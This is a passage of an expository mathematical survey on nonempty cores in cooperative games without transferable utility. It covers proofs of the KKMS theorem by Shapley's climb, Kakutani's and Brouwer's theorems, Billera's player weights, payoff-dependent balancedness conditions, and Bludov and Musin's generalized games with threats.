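Suppose $p$ belongs to $C_S$ and lies on the face of a coalition $T$ other than the grand coalition. The starting payoffs of the members of $T$ sum to $-nM$, and $T$ has fewer than $n$ members, so some member $j$ starts below $-M$. No single player can block $x(p)$, so it gives everyone at least 0. Raising $j$'s payoff to at least 0 takes more than $M$, so $t(p) > M$. By the choice of $M$, $x(p)$ also gives each member of $S$ less than $M$, so every member of $S$ starts below $M - t(p)$, which is negative. Players outside $T$ start at 0, so $S$ contains none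 of them. Every $p$ belongs to at least one set $C_S$, so the sets $C_S$ with $S \subseteq T$ cover the face of $T$.

The KKMS theorem gives a point $p$ that belongs to $C_S$ for every $S$ in some balanced collection. All these coalitions can secure $x(p)$, so if the game is balanced, $x(p)$ belongs to $V(N)$. Since no coalition can block $x(p)$, it is then in the core.

Raising everyone's payoff by the same amount only pairs points of the simplex with payoff vectors. It doesn't compare utilities between players, because any increasing rescaling of one player's utility would change the pairing but not the set of unblocked vectors.

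In the three-player cycle, $M = 3$ works, and the corners are then $(-9,0,0)$, $(0,-9,0)$ and $(0,0,-9)$. The table shows the climb from five points when the joint project gives each player $g < 1$.

| Starting point $p$ | $t(p)$ | Vector reached | Coalitions that can secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-9, 0, 0)$ | 9 | $(0, 9, 9)$ | $\{1\}$ |
| $(-5, -4, 0)$ | 5 | $(0, 1, 5)$ | $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ |
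| $(-4.5, -4.5, 0)$ | 5.5 | $(1, 1, 5.5)$ | $\{1,2\}$ |
| $(-4, -3, -2)$ | 4 | $(0, 1, 2)$ | $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,1\}$ |
| $(-3, -3, -3)$ | 4 | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,1\}$ |

The first three points are on the boundary, where a player whose payoff starts at 0 soon demands more than any coalition can give her. Three sets meet at the fourth point, but all three coalitions include player 1, so they are not balanced. The sets of the three pairs meet only at the centre, which gives $(1,1,1)$, the vector that Scarf's algorithm found.

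Bludov and Musin cover a whole plane instead of a simplex and prove that the points with balanced labels form an exact copy of the fractional core. By the same reasoning, the set $C_N$ of the grand coalition is a copy of the core. In the cycle, $C_N$ is empty for $g < 1$, just the centre at $g = 1$, and a regular hexagon around the centre for $g$ between 1 and 2.

The theorem guarantees a common point but does not determine which other coalitions can secure the resulting vector. Philip Reny and Myrna Wooders proved in 1998 that one can choose the point so that the collection of all coalitions whose sets contain it is also partnered. In a partnered collection, if player $i$ belongs to every coalition that contains $j$, then $j$ belongs to every coalition that contains $i$, so dependence is mutual. Kannai and Wooders strengthened this result in *A Further Extension of the KKMS Theorem* (2000),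 showing that all the coalitions in the collection can have positive weights. In the earlier game where player 1 needs either player 2 or player 3 as a partner, $(1,1,0)$ is in the core but is not partnered, because player 2 depends on player 1 while player 1 could turn to player 3. The only partnered vector in that core is $(1,0,0)$.

### A short proof by Kakutani's theorem

Shapley and Vohra proved the KKMS theorem without counting cells. They derived it from Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists already used to prove that markets have equilibria. Let $F$ assign to each point $y$ of a compact convex set a nonempty convex subset $F(y)$ of the same set. Suppose $F$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $y_k$ converges to $y$, and points $z_k$ of $F(y_k)$ converge to $z$, then $z$ belongs to $F(y)$. Then, by Kakutani's theorem, some $y$ belongs to $F(y)$.

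Let $\Delta$ be the set of vectors with nonnegative coordinates that sum to 1, and let $G(x)$ be the convex hull of the points $m^S$ for all coalitions $S$ with $x \in C_S$. The aim is to find an $x$ for which $G(x)$ contains $m^N$. A natural first try is to map $x$ to the set of all points $x + m^N - g$ with $g$ in $G(x)$, because $x$ belongs to this set exactly when $m^N$ is in $G(x)$. However, the set may contain points outside $\Delta$.

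Shapley and Vohra therefore use the larger simplex $\Delta'$ of vectors whose coordinates sum to 1 and are all at least $-1$. The function

$$h_i(y) = \frac{\max(y_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(y_j, 0)}$$

brings each point of $\Delta'$ back into $\Delta$ and leaves the points of $\Delta$ where they are. For $y$ in $\Delta'$, let $L(y)$ contain the coalitions $S$ for which $h(y) \in C_S$ and $y_i \ge 0$ for every member $i$. Let $G'(y)$ be the convex hull of their points $m^S$, and define

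$$F(y) = \{\, h(y) + m^N - g : g \in G'(y) \,\}.$$

This rule satisfies Kakutani's conditions. If $T$ is the set of players with $y_i > 0$, then $h(y)$ lies on the face of $T$, so the condition on the faces gives some $S \subseteq T$ with $h(y) \in C_S$. This $S$ belongs to $L(y)$, so $F(y)$ is not empty. $F(y)$ is convex because $G'(y)$ is. Its points lie in $\Delta'$ because their coordinates sum to 1 and are at least $0 + 1/n - 1$. The graph is closed because the sets $C_S$ are closed, $h$ is continuous, and $y_i \ge 0$ still holds in the limit. Shapley and Vohra point out that the graph may not be closed with the strict inequality that Michael Todd used in lecture notes from 1978.

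Therefore some $y$ satisfies $y = h(y) + m^N - g$ with $g$ in $G'(y)$. Suppose $y_i < 0$ for some $i$. Then $h_i(y) = 0$, and $g_i = 0$ because no coalition in $L(y)$ contains $i$. This gives $y_i = 1/n$, a contradiction. So $y$ has no negative coordinates and belongs to $\Delta$, where $h(y) = y$. The equation reduces to $g = m^N$, so the coalitions whose sets contain $y$ form a balanced collection, which proves the theorem.

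The centre has no special role in this argument. Kulpa uses almost the same construction to show that the convex hulls $G(x)$ together still cover the whole simplex if one replaces $m^N$ with any point of the simplex and each $m^S$ with any point of the face of $S$.

*An elementary proof of the Knaster-Kuratowski-Mazurkiewicz-Shapley Theorem* (Krasa and Yannelis, 1994) uses only Brouwer's theorem, not Kakutani's extension of it to set-valued rules. If the KKMS theorem were false, $m^N$ would lie outside $G(x)$ for every $x$, so for each $x$ some vector $v$ would satisfy $v \cdot g > v \cdot m^N$ for all $g$ in $G(x)$. Krasa and Yannelis show that one can choose such a vector $f(x)$ at every point so that it varies continuously. Brouwer's theorem then gives a point $x^*$ that minimizes $f(x^*) \cdot y$ over all $y$ in the simplex.

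Let $T$ be the set of players with positive coordinates in $x^*$. Since $x^*$ is in the interior of the face of $T$, $f(x^*) \cdot y$ is the same for every $y$ on that face. Some $S \subseteq T$ has $x^* \in C_S$, and $m^S$ lies on the face because $S \subseteq T$, so $f(x^*) \cdot x^* = f(x^*) \cdot m^S$. By the choice of $f$, this value exceeds $f(x^*) \cdot m^N$, which contradicts the choice of $x^*$. The same tools prove the Gale–Nikaido–Debreu theorem, which economists use to show that market-clearing prices exist.

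Two other papers simplified the derivation. Komiya (1994), in *A Simple Proof of K-K-M-S Theorem*, kept Kakutani's theorem and combined it with two standard tools, the separation of convex sets and Claude Berge's maximum theorem. Herings (1997), in *An extremely simple proof of the K-K-M-S Theorem*, needed only Brouwer's theorem and elementary calculus. He constructed an explicit function whose fixed points correspond to the balanced intersection points together with their weights, so a numerical method for finding fixed points can search for both at once. Herings also observed that his proof covers π-balanced versions under weaker conditions than Billera had imposed.

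### Comparison with Scarf's proof

Shapley thought his proof shorter and easier to follow than Scarf's, because games enter it only at the end. He also credited Scarf with pioneering work in what he called ordinal programming. Both proofs need the same assumptions about the sets $V(S)$.

The two methods produce different errors if we stop them early. At a finite stage, Scarf's vector is exactly feasible for every coalition in the balanced collection, because it lies below vectors on their lists. Some coalition may still block it with a vector missing from its list, although at least one member would then gain very little. Shapley's path ends at a small balanced cell, and the vector $x(p)$ for any corner $p$ of that cell is exactly unblocked. But each coalition in the collection labels a different corner, so $x(p)$ may slightly exceed what some of them can achieve. If no two corners differ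 by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate, lowering every payoff in $x(p)$ by $2\delta$ makes it feasible for all the coalitions in the collection.

Scarf's algorithm gives an exact answer for a game with finite lists, such as the cycle, where it took three rounds. Shapley's search needs finer and finer subdivisions even for such a game. The subdivision in his appendix cuts each triangle into six and reduces the largest diameter by at least a third in each round. It takes 12 rounds to guarantee cells a hundred times smaller in diameter than the original triangle, and by then there are more than two billion cells. A program need not list them all, because the path visits only some of them and a simple rule identifies the next one.

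The fixed-point proofs show that a solution exists without constructing a path to it, so computing the solution requires a separate method for finding the fixed point. But they are short and rest on theorems that most mathematical economists know. Scarf's lemma remains more convenient when the problem is finite from the start, as with fractional matchings.

### Linear-programming duality from the same kind of theorem

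*Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* derives both Bondareva's theorem for TU games and Scarf's theorem from one covering theorem. The two theorems share a condition, but Bondareva originally proved hers with linear programming and Scarf proved his by pivoting on orderings.

Recall that, for a TU game, duality equates the smallest total payoff that satisfies every coalition with the largest weighted sum of values. The duality theorem has an easy part and a hard part. The easy part, weak duality, says that no weighted sum can exceed the total of an unblocked vector $x$. For any balancing weights,

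$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = \sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge \sum_S \lambda_S v(S).$$

The hard part is finding an $x$ and weights that make the two sides equal. Equality requires every coalition $S$ with positive weight to get exactly $v(S)$, a condition called complementary slackness. Such an $x$ is in the fractional core.

The new proof finds this pair by an upward search like Shapley's. It starts at each point in the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, moves up until every constraint holds, and assigns the point to the constraints satisfied last. The plane has no faces, so the proof compresses it into a ball. Far from the origin, the linear terms dominate and determine which constraints appear at the edge of the ball, which gives the boundary condition for a KKMS-type covering theorem.

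Since only the behaviour far away matters, the boundaries of the constraints can bend in between. In the three-player cycle with transfers, the pair $\{1,2\}$ can secure every vector with $x_1 + x_2 \le 3$. Without transfers it can secure those with $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 \le 1$, which we can also write as

$$x_1 + x_2 \le 3 - |x_1 - x_2 - 1|.$$

The last term bends the straight boundary into a corner at $(2,1)$. The general theorem in the paper allows any continuous bend that does not push a boundary outwards in proportion to the distance, as long as enough constraints stay nearly straight. The author reports that he reached the final version of this theorem in discussion with an AI system. NTU games meet its conditions once we discard payoffs that cannot matter for the core. The bounds on coalitions' payoffs limit the outward bends, and the constraints of single players are completely straight.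 The theorem then gives an unblocked vector and balancing weights that satisfy complementary slackness, and Scarf's theorem follows from balancedness in one step.

The hard part of duality, which makes balancedness sufficient for a nonempty core, therefore still holds when utility is not transferable. The easy part, weak duality, makes balancedness necessary in TU games. If $x$ is in the core, its total is at most $v(N)$, so by weak duality no balanced weighted sum of coalition values can exceed $v(N)$. This argument adds payoffs across players and needs payoff sets with straight boundaries.

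When the boundaries bend, the paper obtains only a lower bound on the total of an unblocked vector, and this bound can be far too low. In the cycle with transfers, the bound is the 4.5 found earlier, and $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ attains it. Without transfers, and with $g \le 1$, every unblocked vector has a total of at least 3, but the best bound that any balancing weights give is 0.

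## Weaker conditions than Scarf's, and the exact one

A TU game has a nonempty core only if it is balanced, but some unbalanced NTU games also have one. Louis Billera found a sufficient condition weaker than Scarf's in the 1960s, and later authors weakened it further until it was also necessary.

### Unbalanced games with a nonempty core

Let $V(\{1,2\})$ consist of the vectors with $2x_1 + x_2 \le 3$ and $V(N)$ of those with $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 2$. Every other coalition can give its members at most 0. In the grand coalition, another player can gain one unit for each unit that one player gives up. In $\{1,2\}$, player 2 can gain two units for each unit that player 1 gives up.

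The vector $(0,3,0)$ is feasible for $\{1,2\}$ and for $\{3\}$, which form a partition, but its total of 3 is more than the grand coalition can provide, so the game is not balanced. However, $(3/2, 0, 1/2)$ is in the core because its total is 2, nobody gets less than 0, and $2 \cdot 3/2 + 0 = 3$, so the pair cannot give both its members more. The core is the triangle with corners $(2,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(3/2,0,1/2)$.

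Scarf's condition fails because the pair can give player 2 more than the grand coalition can. But the pair can give her 3 only if player 1 gets nothing, and player 1 would not leave the grand coalition for that. If we change the grand coalition's total from 2 to $c$, the core is nonempty exactly when $c \ge 3/2$. Scarf's condition requires $c \ge 3$, even if we test only nonnegative payoff vectors.

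In this game the grand coalition cannot match one of its own partitions, but an unbalanced game can have a nonempty core even when the grand coalition can match them all. For example, the joint project in the three-player cycle could instead give players 1 and 3 a payoff of 2 each and player 2 nothing. The grand coalition can still let any pair work together. Each pair can secure 1 for both its members, but the grand coalition cannot achieve $(1,1,1)$, so the game is unbalanced. Yet $(2,0,2)$ is in the core, because every pair includes player 1 or player 3, and no pair can give either of them more than 2.

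Both proofs of Scarf's theorem apply balancedness only to an unblocked vector, so the theorem still holds if we require the condition only for such vectors. This does not help in either example, since $(0,3,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ are unblocked.

### Billera's player weights

Billera (1968), in *On Cores and Bargaining Sets for n-Person Cooperative Games Without Side Payments*, let players count unequally within a coalition. Each coalition $S$ has a vector $\pi_S$ of player weights, which are nonnegative, sum to 1 and are zero for players outside $S$. In the grand coalition every player's weight is positive. A collection $\mathcal{B}$ is π-balanced if there are nonnegative balancing weights $\lambda_S$ with

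$$\sum_{S \in \mathcal{B}} \lambda_S \pi_S = \pi_N.$$

A game is π-balanced if every payoff vector that is feasible for all the coalitions in some π-balanced collection is also feasible for the grand coalition. If the members of each coalition have equal weights, $\pi_S$ is the centre $m^S$ of the coalition's face, and π-balancedness reduces to Scarf's condition.

We can read $\pi_N$ as the amount of time each player has, and $\pi_S$ as the share of a coalition's time each member must supply. In the last version of the cycle, suppose player 2 has three hours and the others have one hour each, while the two members of a pair still contribute equally. Players 1 and 3 have only two hours between them, so player 2 cannot spend all her time in pairs. In any collection without the grand coalition, she must spend some time alone, so a vector feasible for all its coalitions gives her at most 0. Such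 a vector gives players 1 and 3 at most 2 each, so it is no higher than $(2,0,2)$, and the game is π-balanced.

When $V(S)$ is a half-space, the player weights give the rates at which members can trade utility. Billera compared them to taxes. If the boundary of $V(S)$ has coefficient $b_i$ for player $i$, then giving her $x_i$ costs the coalition $b_i x_i$. The difference, $(b_i - 1)x_i$, is a tax that goes to an outside agent. The tax rate, $b_i - 1$, may depend on how far the player must travel or how desirable she is as a partner. In our first example, the pair pays a 100% tax on player 1's payoff and none on player 2's.

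If we divide the coefficients 2 and 1 by their sum, we get the weights $(2/3, 1/3)$ for the pair $\{1,2\}$. With equal weights in all other coalitions, the first example is π-balanced. To see this, take a vector $x$ that is feasible for all the coalitions with positive balancing weight, and suppose the grand coalition is not one of them. Then

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{3} = \sum_S \lambda_S\, \pi_S \cdot x \;\le\; \lambda_{\{1,2\}} \cdot \frac{2x_1 + x_2}{3} \;\le\; \lambda_{\{1,2\}},$$

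because every other coalition contributes at most 0. Player 1's weights must add up to $1/3$, and the pair uses $2/3$ of its balancing weight on her, so $\lambda_{\{1,2\}}$ is at most $1/2$. The total payoff is then at most $3/2$, which the grand coalition can provide. The partition into $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ no longer counts as balanced. When player 1's time runs out, player 2 still has half of hers and must spend it in a coalition that gives her at most 0.

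Billera used Scarf's lemma to prove that a game has a nonempty core if it is π-balanced for some choice of player weights. The weights replace the 1s in the matrix $B$, the vector $b$ becomes $\pi_N$, and the rest of the argument stays almost the same.

Changing the weights in the grand coalition alone can change whether a game passes the test. In an example of Billera's without any transfers, the pair $\{1,2\}$ can get $(4,3)$, $\{2,3\}$ can get $(4,3)$ and $\{1,3\}$ can get $(2,5)$, with payoffs listed in player order. The grand coalition has two options, $(4,3,0)$ and $(2,4,3)$, and a player alone gets 0. With equal weights in every coalition, the partition into $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2\}$ is balanced and supports $(2,0,5)$, which the grand coalition cannot match, so the game fails. Billera kept equal weights in the pairs but gave the three players weights in the ratio $1:2:3$ in the grand coalition.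 The partition is then no longer balanced, because players 1 and 3 have equal weights in their pair but unequal weights in the grand coalition. The game now passes the test, and $(2,4,3)$ is in the core.

For games in which every $V(S)$ is a half-space, the theorem has a converse. Write $V(S)$ as the set of vectors with $\pi_S \cdot x \le v(S)$, and suppose $x^*$ is in the core. No coalition blocks $x^*$, so $\pi_S \cdot x^* \ge v(S)$ for every $S$. For any π-balanced collection, it follows that

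$$\sum_S \lambda_S v(S) \;\le\; \sum_S \lambda_S\, \pi_S \cdot x^* = \pi_N \cdot x^* \;\le\; v(N).$$

If $x$ is feasible for every coalition in the collection, then $\pi_N \cdot x$ is at most the sum on the left, so $x$ is feasible for the grand coalition. This is the weak duality argument for TU games, with player weights added. The weights come from the boundaries of $V(S)$, so only one system of weights needs to be checked.

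Billera showed that a game with a nonempty core is also π-balanced for some player weights π if only $V(N)$ is a half-space and the other sets are convex. Given a core point $x^*$, each smaller coalition's set lies on one side of some hyperplane through $x^*$. If we enlarge each of these sets to the half-space on that side, $x^*$ stays in the core. The enlarged game is therefore π-balanced, and so is the original, because its smaller coalitions can secure no more than they can in the enlarged game.

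### Games that defeat every fixed system of weights

Billera also found a game with a nonempty core that is not π-balanced for any π. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004) analyse it in this form in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*. The grand coalition can secure the vectors with $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_3 \le 0$. The pair $\{1,2\}$ can divide 2 in any way, and every other coalition gives its members at most 0. An unblocked vector must give players 1 and 2 a total of at least 2 and player 3 at least 0. The grand coalition can do this only with $(1,1,0)$, so the core contains only that vector.

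Choose any player weights and let the pair $\{1,2\}$ use up time until one of its members has none left. There are three cases:

- If both run out together, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ are π-balanced, and both can secure $(2,0,0)$.
- If player 1 runs out first, player 2 spends the rest of her time alone. The collection $\{1,2\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ also supports $(2,0,0)$.
- If player 2 runs out first, the collection $\{1,2\}$, $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$ supports $(0,2,0)$.

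The grand coalition can secure neither vector, so the weights must exclude both. But player 1 must have the larger weight in the pair to exclude $(0,2,0)$, and player 2 must have the larger weight to exclude $(2,0,0)$, so no fixed weights work.

In this game $V(N)$ has a corner. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, give an example where $V(N)$ is a half-space and the condition fails because of the pairs. A player alone gets 1, the grand coalition can divide 3 in any way, and each pair can give one member 2 and the other 1. The only core point is $(1,1,1)$. For any fixed player weights, either $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ or $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ is π-balanced, since the triangles that these collections form together cover the simplex. The first supports $(1,2,1)$ and the second $(1,1,2)$, and each of these vectors totals 4, more than the 3 available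 to the grand coalition. Billera's extension of the converse does not apply because the pairs' sets are not convex. In both games the vectors that violate the condition are unblocked, so leaving blocked vectors out of the test would not help.

### Weights that depend on the payoffs

Predtetchinski and Herings let the player weights change with the proposed payoff vector. A rule $\Pi$ assigns to each vector $x$ a nonempty convex set $\Pi(x)$ of systems of player weights, and its graph must be closed, as in Kakutani's theorem. A player's weight may now be zero even in the grand coalition. The game is Π-balanced if the following holds for every $x$ and every $\pi$ in $\Pi(x)$: whenever

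$$\sum_S \lambda_S \pi_S = \pi_N, \quad \lambda_S \ge 0, \quad \text{and } x \in V(S) \text{ for every } S \text{ with } \lambda_S > 0,$$

then $x$ is in $V(N)$. A rule that always assigns the same single system gives Billera's condition. Predtetchinski and Herings proved that the core is nonempty if and only if the game is Π-balanced for some rule $\Pi$.

One rule that works in Billera's counterexample gives the larger weight in the pair $\{1,2\}$ to the player with the lower payoff, allows any division of the weight if their payoffs are equal, and gives the members of every other coalition equal weights. Suppose a collection includes $\{1,2\}$ but not the grand coalition. If player 1 has the higher payoff, she has the smaller weight in the pair, so she must also spend time in another coalition, where she gets at most 0. Player 2, whose payoff is lower, then gets less than 0. The same holds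 with the players exchanged. If their payoffs are equal, neither gets more than 1, and player 3 gets at most 0 in any case. The grand coalition can therefore secure every vector that the test considers.

Predtetchinski and Herings do not write out the proof that the condition is sufficient, but they point to a version of the KKMS theorem that follows from Kakutani's theorem. We can prove sufficiency with the climb from Shapley's proof. Recall that each point $p$ of a simplex leads to an unblocked vector $x(p)$, and that the labels of $p$ are the coalitions that can secure $x(p)$. Let $p_i$ be the coordinates of $p$ relative to the corners, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. If $p_i = 0$, no label of $p$ contains player $i$.

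Consider triples of a point $p$, a system of player weights $\pi$ and a list of balancing weights $\lambda$ that sum to 1. Let $z = \pi_N - \sum_S \lambda_S \pi_S$, which measures how far the weights are from balancing. Assign to each triple all the triples $(p', \pi', \lambda')$ such that

- $\pi'$ belongs to $\Pi(x(p))$,
- $\lambda'$ is positive only for labels of $p$,
- $p'$ maximises $p' \cdot z$ over the simplex.

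This assignment satisfies Kakutani's conditions, so some triple belongs to the set assigned to it. At that triple, $p$ maximises $p \cdot z$, so $z_i$ equals the highest coordinate of $z$ for every player with $p_i > 0$. The coordinates of $z$ sum to 0, so the highest is at least 0. If $p_i = 0$, the coalitions with positive balancing weight do not contain player $i$, so $z_i$ is her weight in the grand coalition, which is not negative. So no coordinate of $z$ is negative, and since they sum to 0, they are all 0. The weights therefore balance, and every coalition with positive balancing weight can secure $x(p)$. Because the game is Π-balanced, $x(p)$ is in $V(N)$, and hence in the core.

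**Why the condition is necessary.** Let $x^*$ be a point in the core. For any vector $x$ and coalition $S$, raise or lower the payoffs of all members of $S$ by the same amount until the vector lies on the boundary of $V(S)$, and call the result $h_S(x)$. Define the rule by

$$\Pi_S(x) = \{\, \pi_S : \pi_S \cdot h_S(x) = \pi_S \cdot h_S(x^*) \,\},$$

so that the two boundary points are worth the same at the chosen weights. Such weights exist. Neither point can be higher than the other for every member of $S$, because the lower one would then be inside $V(S)$ rather than on its boundary. The sets $\Pi_S(x)$ are convex, and the graph is closed because $h_S$ is continuous.

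Now suppose that the weights balance and $x$ is feasible for every coalition with positive balancing weight. For each of these coalitions, $h_S(x)$ is at least as high as $x$ for every member, since $S$ can secure $x$. Because $S$ cannot block $x^*$, $h_S(x^*)$ is no higher than $x^*$. Hence

$$\pi_S \cdot x \;\le\; \pi_S \cdot h_S(x) = \pi_S \cdot h_S(x^*) \;\le\; \pi_S \cdot x^*.$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_S$ and adding gives $\pi_N \cdot x \le \pi_N \cdot x^*$. Since $x^*$ lies on the boundary of $V(N)$, it equals $h_N(x^*)$, and by the rule $\pi_N \cdot h_N(x^*) = \pi_N \cdot h_N(x)$. So $\pi_N \cdot x \le \pi_N \cdot h_N(x)$. Because $x$ and $h_N(x)$ differ by the same amount for every player, this inequality implies that $x$ is no higher than $h_N(x)$ and so belongs to $V(N)$.

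In Billera's counterexample, this construction gives a different rule from the one above. At $(2,0,0)$, the two members of $\{1,2\}$ have equal weights, but player 1 has all the weight in the grand coalition. Any collection that includes the pair would give player 2 some weight, so it cannot be balanced, and $(2,0,0)$ no longer has to be tested.

### An earlier characterization

In *The core of a cooperative game without side payments* (1987), Hans Keiding and Lars Thorlund-Petersen already gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a nonempty core. They kept Billera's fixed player weights but tested fewer vectors. They put some coalitions before others in an order without cycles, in which no coalition comes before a single player. When they tested a collection, they ignored any vector that can be blocked by a coalition that comes before some member of the collection.

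This condition alone is still not necessary, so they also allow changes to the game. The core of a game is nonempty if and only if we can enlarge the sets of the smaller coalitions, without changing $V(N)$, to get a game that passes their test or is a limit of games that pass it. Enlarging these sets can only make blocking easier, so a core point of the enlarged game is also a core point of the original.

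Predtetchinski and Herings apply this to a version of Billera's counterexample in which players 1 and 2 can each get 1 alone. If the single players come before $\{1,2\}$ in the order, a collection that includes the pair needs testing only on vectors that give players 1 and 2 at least 1 each and player 3 at least 0. The pair has only 2 to divide, so the only such vector is $(1,1,0)$, which the grand coalition can secure. Bonnisseau and Iehlé simplify the characterization by dropping the order and testing only vectors that no coalition can block. Predtetchinski and Herings see it as an advantage that their own condition applies to the game itself, without an enlarged game or a sequence of approximations.

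### When the exact condition helps

The necessity proof builds the rule $\Pi$ from a core point, so it doesn't help someone who hasn't found one. The enlarged game in the example for Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen's condition has the same drawback, since players 1 and 2 can get exactly their core payoffs alone. In general, finding a suitable rule may be as hard as finding a core point.

The exact condition is also much less useful than the Bondareva–Shapley theorem for showing that a core is empty. A single violated inequality proves that a TU game has an empty core, but in an NTU game, the failure of one rule gives no information about the infinitely many others. The condition is therefore not a practical test, and it is useful mainly when the structure of the game suggests the weights in advance.

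Convex games are one such case. Billera gave a necessary and sufficient condition for games in which every $V(S)$ is convex, and Bonnisseau and Iehlé derive its sufficiency from payoff-dependent weights. For each smaller coalition $S$, choose a nonnegative vector $b_S$, not all zero, for which $b_S \cdot x$ has a finite upper limit $\sigma_S$ on $V(S)$. The game passes if, for all $\lambda_S \ge 0$,

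$$\sum_{S \ne N} \lambda_S \sigma_S \;\le\; \sup_{x \in V(N)} \Big( \sum_{S \ne N} \lambda_S b_S \Big) \cdot x.$$

The smaller coalitions have fixed weights here, and only the grand coalition's weights depend on the payoffs. In Billera's counterexample, the pair's boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, so a natural choice is $b_{\{1,2\}} = (1,1,0)$, with $\sigma_{\{1,2\}} = 2$. The other coalitions can use a 1 for each member, with $\sigma_S = 0$. The left side is then $2\lambda_{\{1,2\}}$. On the right, players 1 and 2 each have a coefficient of at least $\lambda_{\{1,2\}}$ and can each get 1, so the right side is at least as large. We can find these vectors from the game without knowing its core. But if the sets $V(S)$ have curved boundaries, $b_S$ can be chosen in many ways, and the proof of necessity again uses a core point to select the right ones.

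Payoff-dependent weights can also pick out particular core points. Bonnisseau and Iehlé developed their version independently of Predtetchinski and Herings. Their condition tests only vectors on the boundary of the union of the sets $V(S)$, and the grand coalition's weights follow a separate rule. If a game meets this condition, it has some core point $x$ at which the weights of the coalitions that can just secure $x$ balance. Their proof treats such a point as an equilibrium of an imaginary economy with two production sets, where the player weights serve as prices.

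Bonnisseau and Iehlé use this to recover a result of Philip Reny and Myrna Wooders, that the core of a balanced game contains a partnered vector. For each pair of players $i$ and $j$, let $c_{ij}(x)$ measure how far $x$ is out of reach for coalitions that contain $j$ but not $i$. It is zero if at least one such coalition can secure $x$, and a high value means that $j$ depends heavily on $i$. Bonnisseau and Iehlé keep equal weights in the smaller coalitions and shift the grand coalition's weights according to the differences $c_{ij}(x) - c_{ji}(x)$. In a balanced game, their theorem gives a core point at which these differences sum to zero for each player, so that others depend on her in total as much as she depends on them. They obtain the partnered vector from this property.

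A further extension covers coalitions whose possibilities depend on what outsiders do. Aumann's α and β readings fix in advance how outsiders respond. Bonnisseau and Iehlé instead let the sets $V(S)$ depend on an environment $\theta$, which can include everyone's current actions. They look for an environment $\theta$ and a payoff vector such that the vector is in the core of the game for $\theta$ and $\theta$ is consistent with the vector. Under suitable continuity and convexity assumptions, such a pair exists if the games satisfy payoff-dependent balancedness. The result includes Tatsuro Ichiishi's social coalitional equilibrium, in which each coalition takes outsiders' actions as given when it considers a deviation.

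### Resource vectors instead of coalitions

All the conditions so far keep the same coalitions and change how their members are weighted. Bludov and Musin remove the link between coalitions and players' payoffs. In their generalized games, a coalition becomes a "firm" $i$ with a resource vector $v_i$ and a set $U_i$ of feasible payoff vectors. A set of firms is balanced if nonnegative multiples of their resource vectors add up to a given vector $r$. Billera's condition corresponds to $v_S = \pi_S$ and $r = \pi_N$. Vasil’ev, in *A Fuzzy-Core Extension of Scarf Theorem and Related Topics*, had already replaced membership with levels of participation between 0 and 1, but each level still corresponded to a player with her own payoff. In a generalized game, the number of resources, $d$, can differ from the number of payoffs, $n$.

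With this freedom, even the fractional core can be empty, as in the example of the two hikers who share a single payoff. Bludov and Musin therefore need an additional test for existence, which generalizes Bludov's winding argument for the KKMS theorem. They label the points of a plane by the same climb as in Shapley's proof and follow a closed loop in it, or a sphere in higher dimensions. The firms' resource vectors replace the centres $m^S$, and $r$ replaces $m^N$, after scaling so that the coordinates of each sum to 1. If the loop of averages cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing $r$, the fractional core is nonempty. If the game is also balanced, and one of the firms has resource vector $r$ and acts as the grand coalition, then the core is nonempty. Ordinary NTU games with at least two players always pass the topological part of the test, because the average goes around $r$ exactly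 once.

When there are more resources than payoffs, the test can never succeed, much as a loop in three-dimensional space can always be moved past a point without touching it. Bludov and Musin prove that an arbitrarily small change to such a game can empty the fractional core. For most choices of $r$, a balanced set needs at least $d$ firms, but after small shifts of the sets $U_i$, at most $n$ firms share any label point, which is less than $d$. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if both hikers could reach exactly 500, that height would be in the fractional core, although the slightest difference between their limits would remove it.

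### Threats

In an ordinary game, a coalition can upset an agreement only by offering its own members more. Bludov and Musin use their framework to add threats against outsiders. Besides $V(S)$, a coalition $S$ has a set $T(S)$ of payoffs with which it can threaten the outsiders. For example, a player whom the others abandon might be able to cause them a loss of 1, so they would need at least 1 between them to carry on without her. A coalition can upset a vector that lies in the interior of either set, and Bludov and Musin also count a vector as feasible for $S$ if it lies in either set.

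In their example, no coalition of the three players can produce anything, so without threats the core is $(0,0,0)$. Now player 3 can threaten any agreement that gives players 1 and 2 less than 1 in total, while all other threats are too weak to matter. An agreement that nobody can upset must therefore give players 1 and 2 at least 1 in total and nobody less than 0. To support such a payoff vector, a balanced collection must include coalitions containing players 1 and 2. Only $\{3\}$ has an effective threat, so these coalitions would have to produce the payoffs themselves. They can produce only 0, so the fractional core is empty. If the grand coalition could produce 1, however, dividing it between players 1 and 2 would give a vector in the core.

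More threats can make the fractional core nonempty again. If each of the three players could make the same threat against the other two, $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$ would be in the fractional core, supported by the three single players. Bludov and Musin describe a class of three-player games of this kind in which the average resource vector goes around $r$ twice instead of once. For any number of players, they prove that the fractional core is nonempty under two conditions. First, whenever the players split into two groups, either each group can produce more than the other can threaten, or each can threaten more than the other can produce. Second, if two coalitions can both secure a vector, neither contains the other, and together they do not include everyone, then their union or their intersection must be able to improve strictly on that vector.

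A vector in this fractional core may be unachievable. In the example, no player can produce $1/2$. The vector $(1/2,1/2,1/2)$ counts as feasible for each player only because it lies in the set of payoffs she can threaten. This makes balancedness harder to satisfy, because the grand coalition must be able to produce this vector too. In the example, the grand coalition would need a total of $3/2$, although no smaller coalition can produce anything.

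## Why exchange economies and two-sided matching satisfy the condition

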